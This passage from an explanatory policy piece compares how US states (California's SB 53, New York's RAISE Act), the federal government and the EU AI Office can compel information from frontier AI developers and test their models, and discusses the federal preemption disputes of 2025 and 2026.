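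In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws that the administration considered onerous. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to adopt a uniform national standard, according to Koonin's paper on AI regulation. A bipartisan House draft in June would have temporarily preempted certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

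The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law concerns how AI systems treat people in decisions such as hiring, so a ruling against it would not automatically affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A court could strike down a state law that conflicted with a federal one, but there is no federal disclosure law for frontier models for the two Acts to conflict with.

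As a result, SB 53 remains in force in December 2026, and New York's duties are set to begin on schedule. None of the three main federal bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Such a federal law would set a minimum, and California could still require more.

Under California's SB 53, if the federal government adopts incident reporting requirements at least as strict as the state's, the Office of Emergency Services may designate them. A developer can then meet its state reporting duty by following the federal requirements, though California can still punish a failure to do so. California bars its cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

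### Comparison with the European Union

In the European Union, a national authority probably has to go through the central AI Office to force a model's developer to answer questions, while California's attorney general can subpoena the developer directly. But California is unusual because so many leading developers have their headquarters there. An attorney general in another state may need help from a court in the developer's home state, and a small state may lack the staff to understand the reply.

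The American states have less technical access than the AI Office. They can obtain documents and testimony, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials a procedure for testing a model like the one in Article 92. CAISI can test models under its agreements but can't compel a developer to keep cooperating. In the United States, the federal government therefore has most of the ability to test models and the states have most of the power to compel answers, while the AI Office has both.

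Sharing information could make up for some of that, but American law mostly allows but doesn't require it. Under SB 53, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. California can also share subpoenaed documents with investigators from other states or the federal government if they agree to keep them confidential. No deadline applies in either case.

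The AI Office must answer a national authority's request for model information in a high-risk case within 30 days. US federal testers have no comparable duty to help a state. If New York's new office wanted CAISI's results for a model, it would have to ask CAISI or the developer, and the testing arrangements include confidentiality terms.

American states are free to regulate until Congress validly displaces their laws, whereas in the European Union the Commission's exclusive powers over models and some AI systems displace those of national authorities. Several American authorities may therefore question a developer about the same incident, but California can still investigate if the federal government doesn't act.

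The two systems can also conflict. If a letter like the one Anthropic received in June were in force when the AI Office demanded access to a model, the developer might have to choose between breaking American export law and refusing a European evaluation. A developer that had promptly applied for a licence would have a good defence against a fine, but the AI Office still could not test the model.
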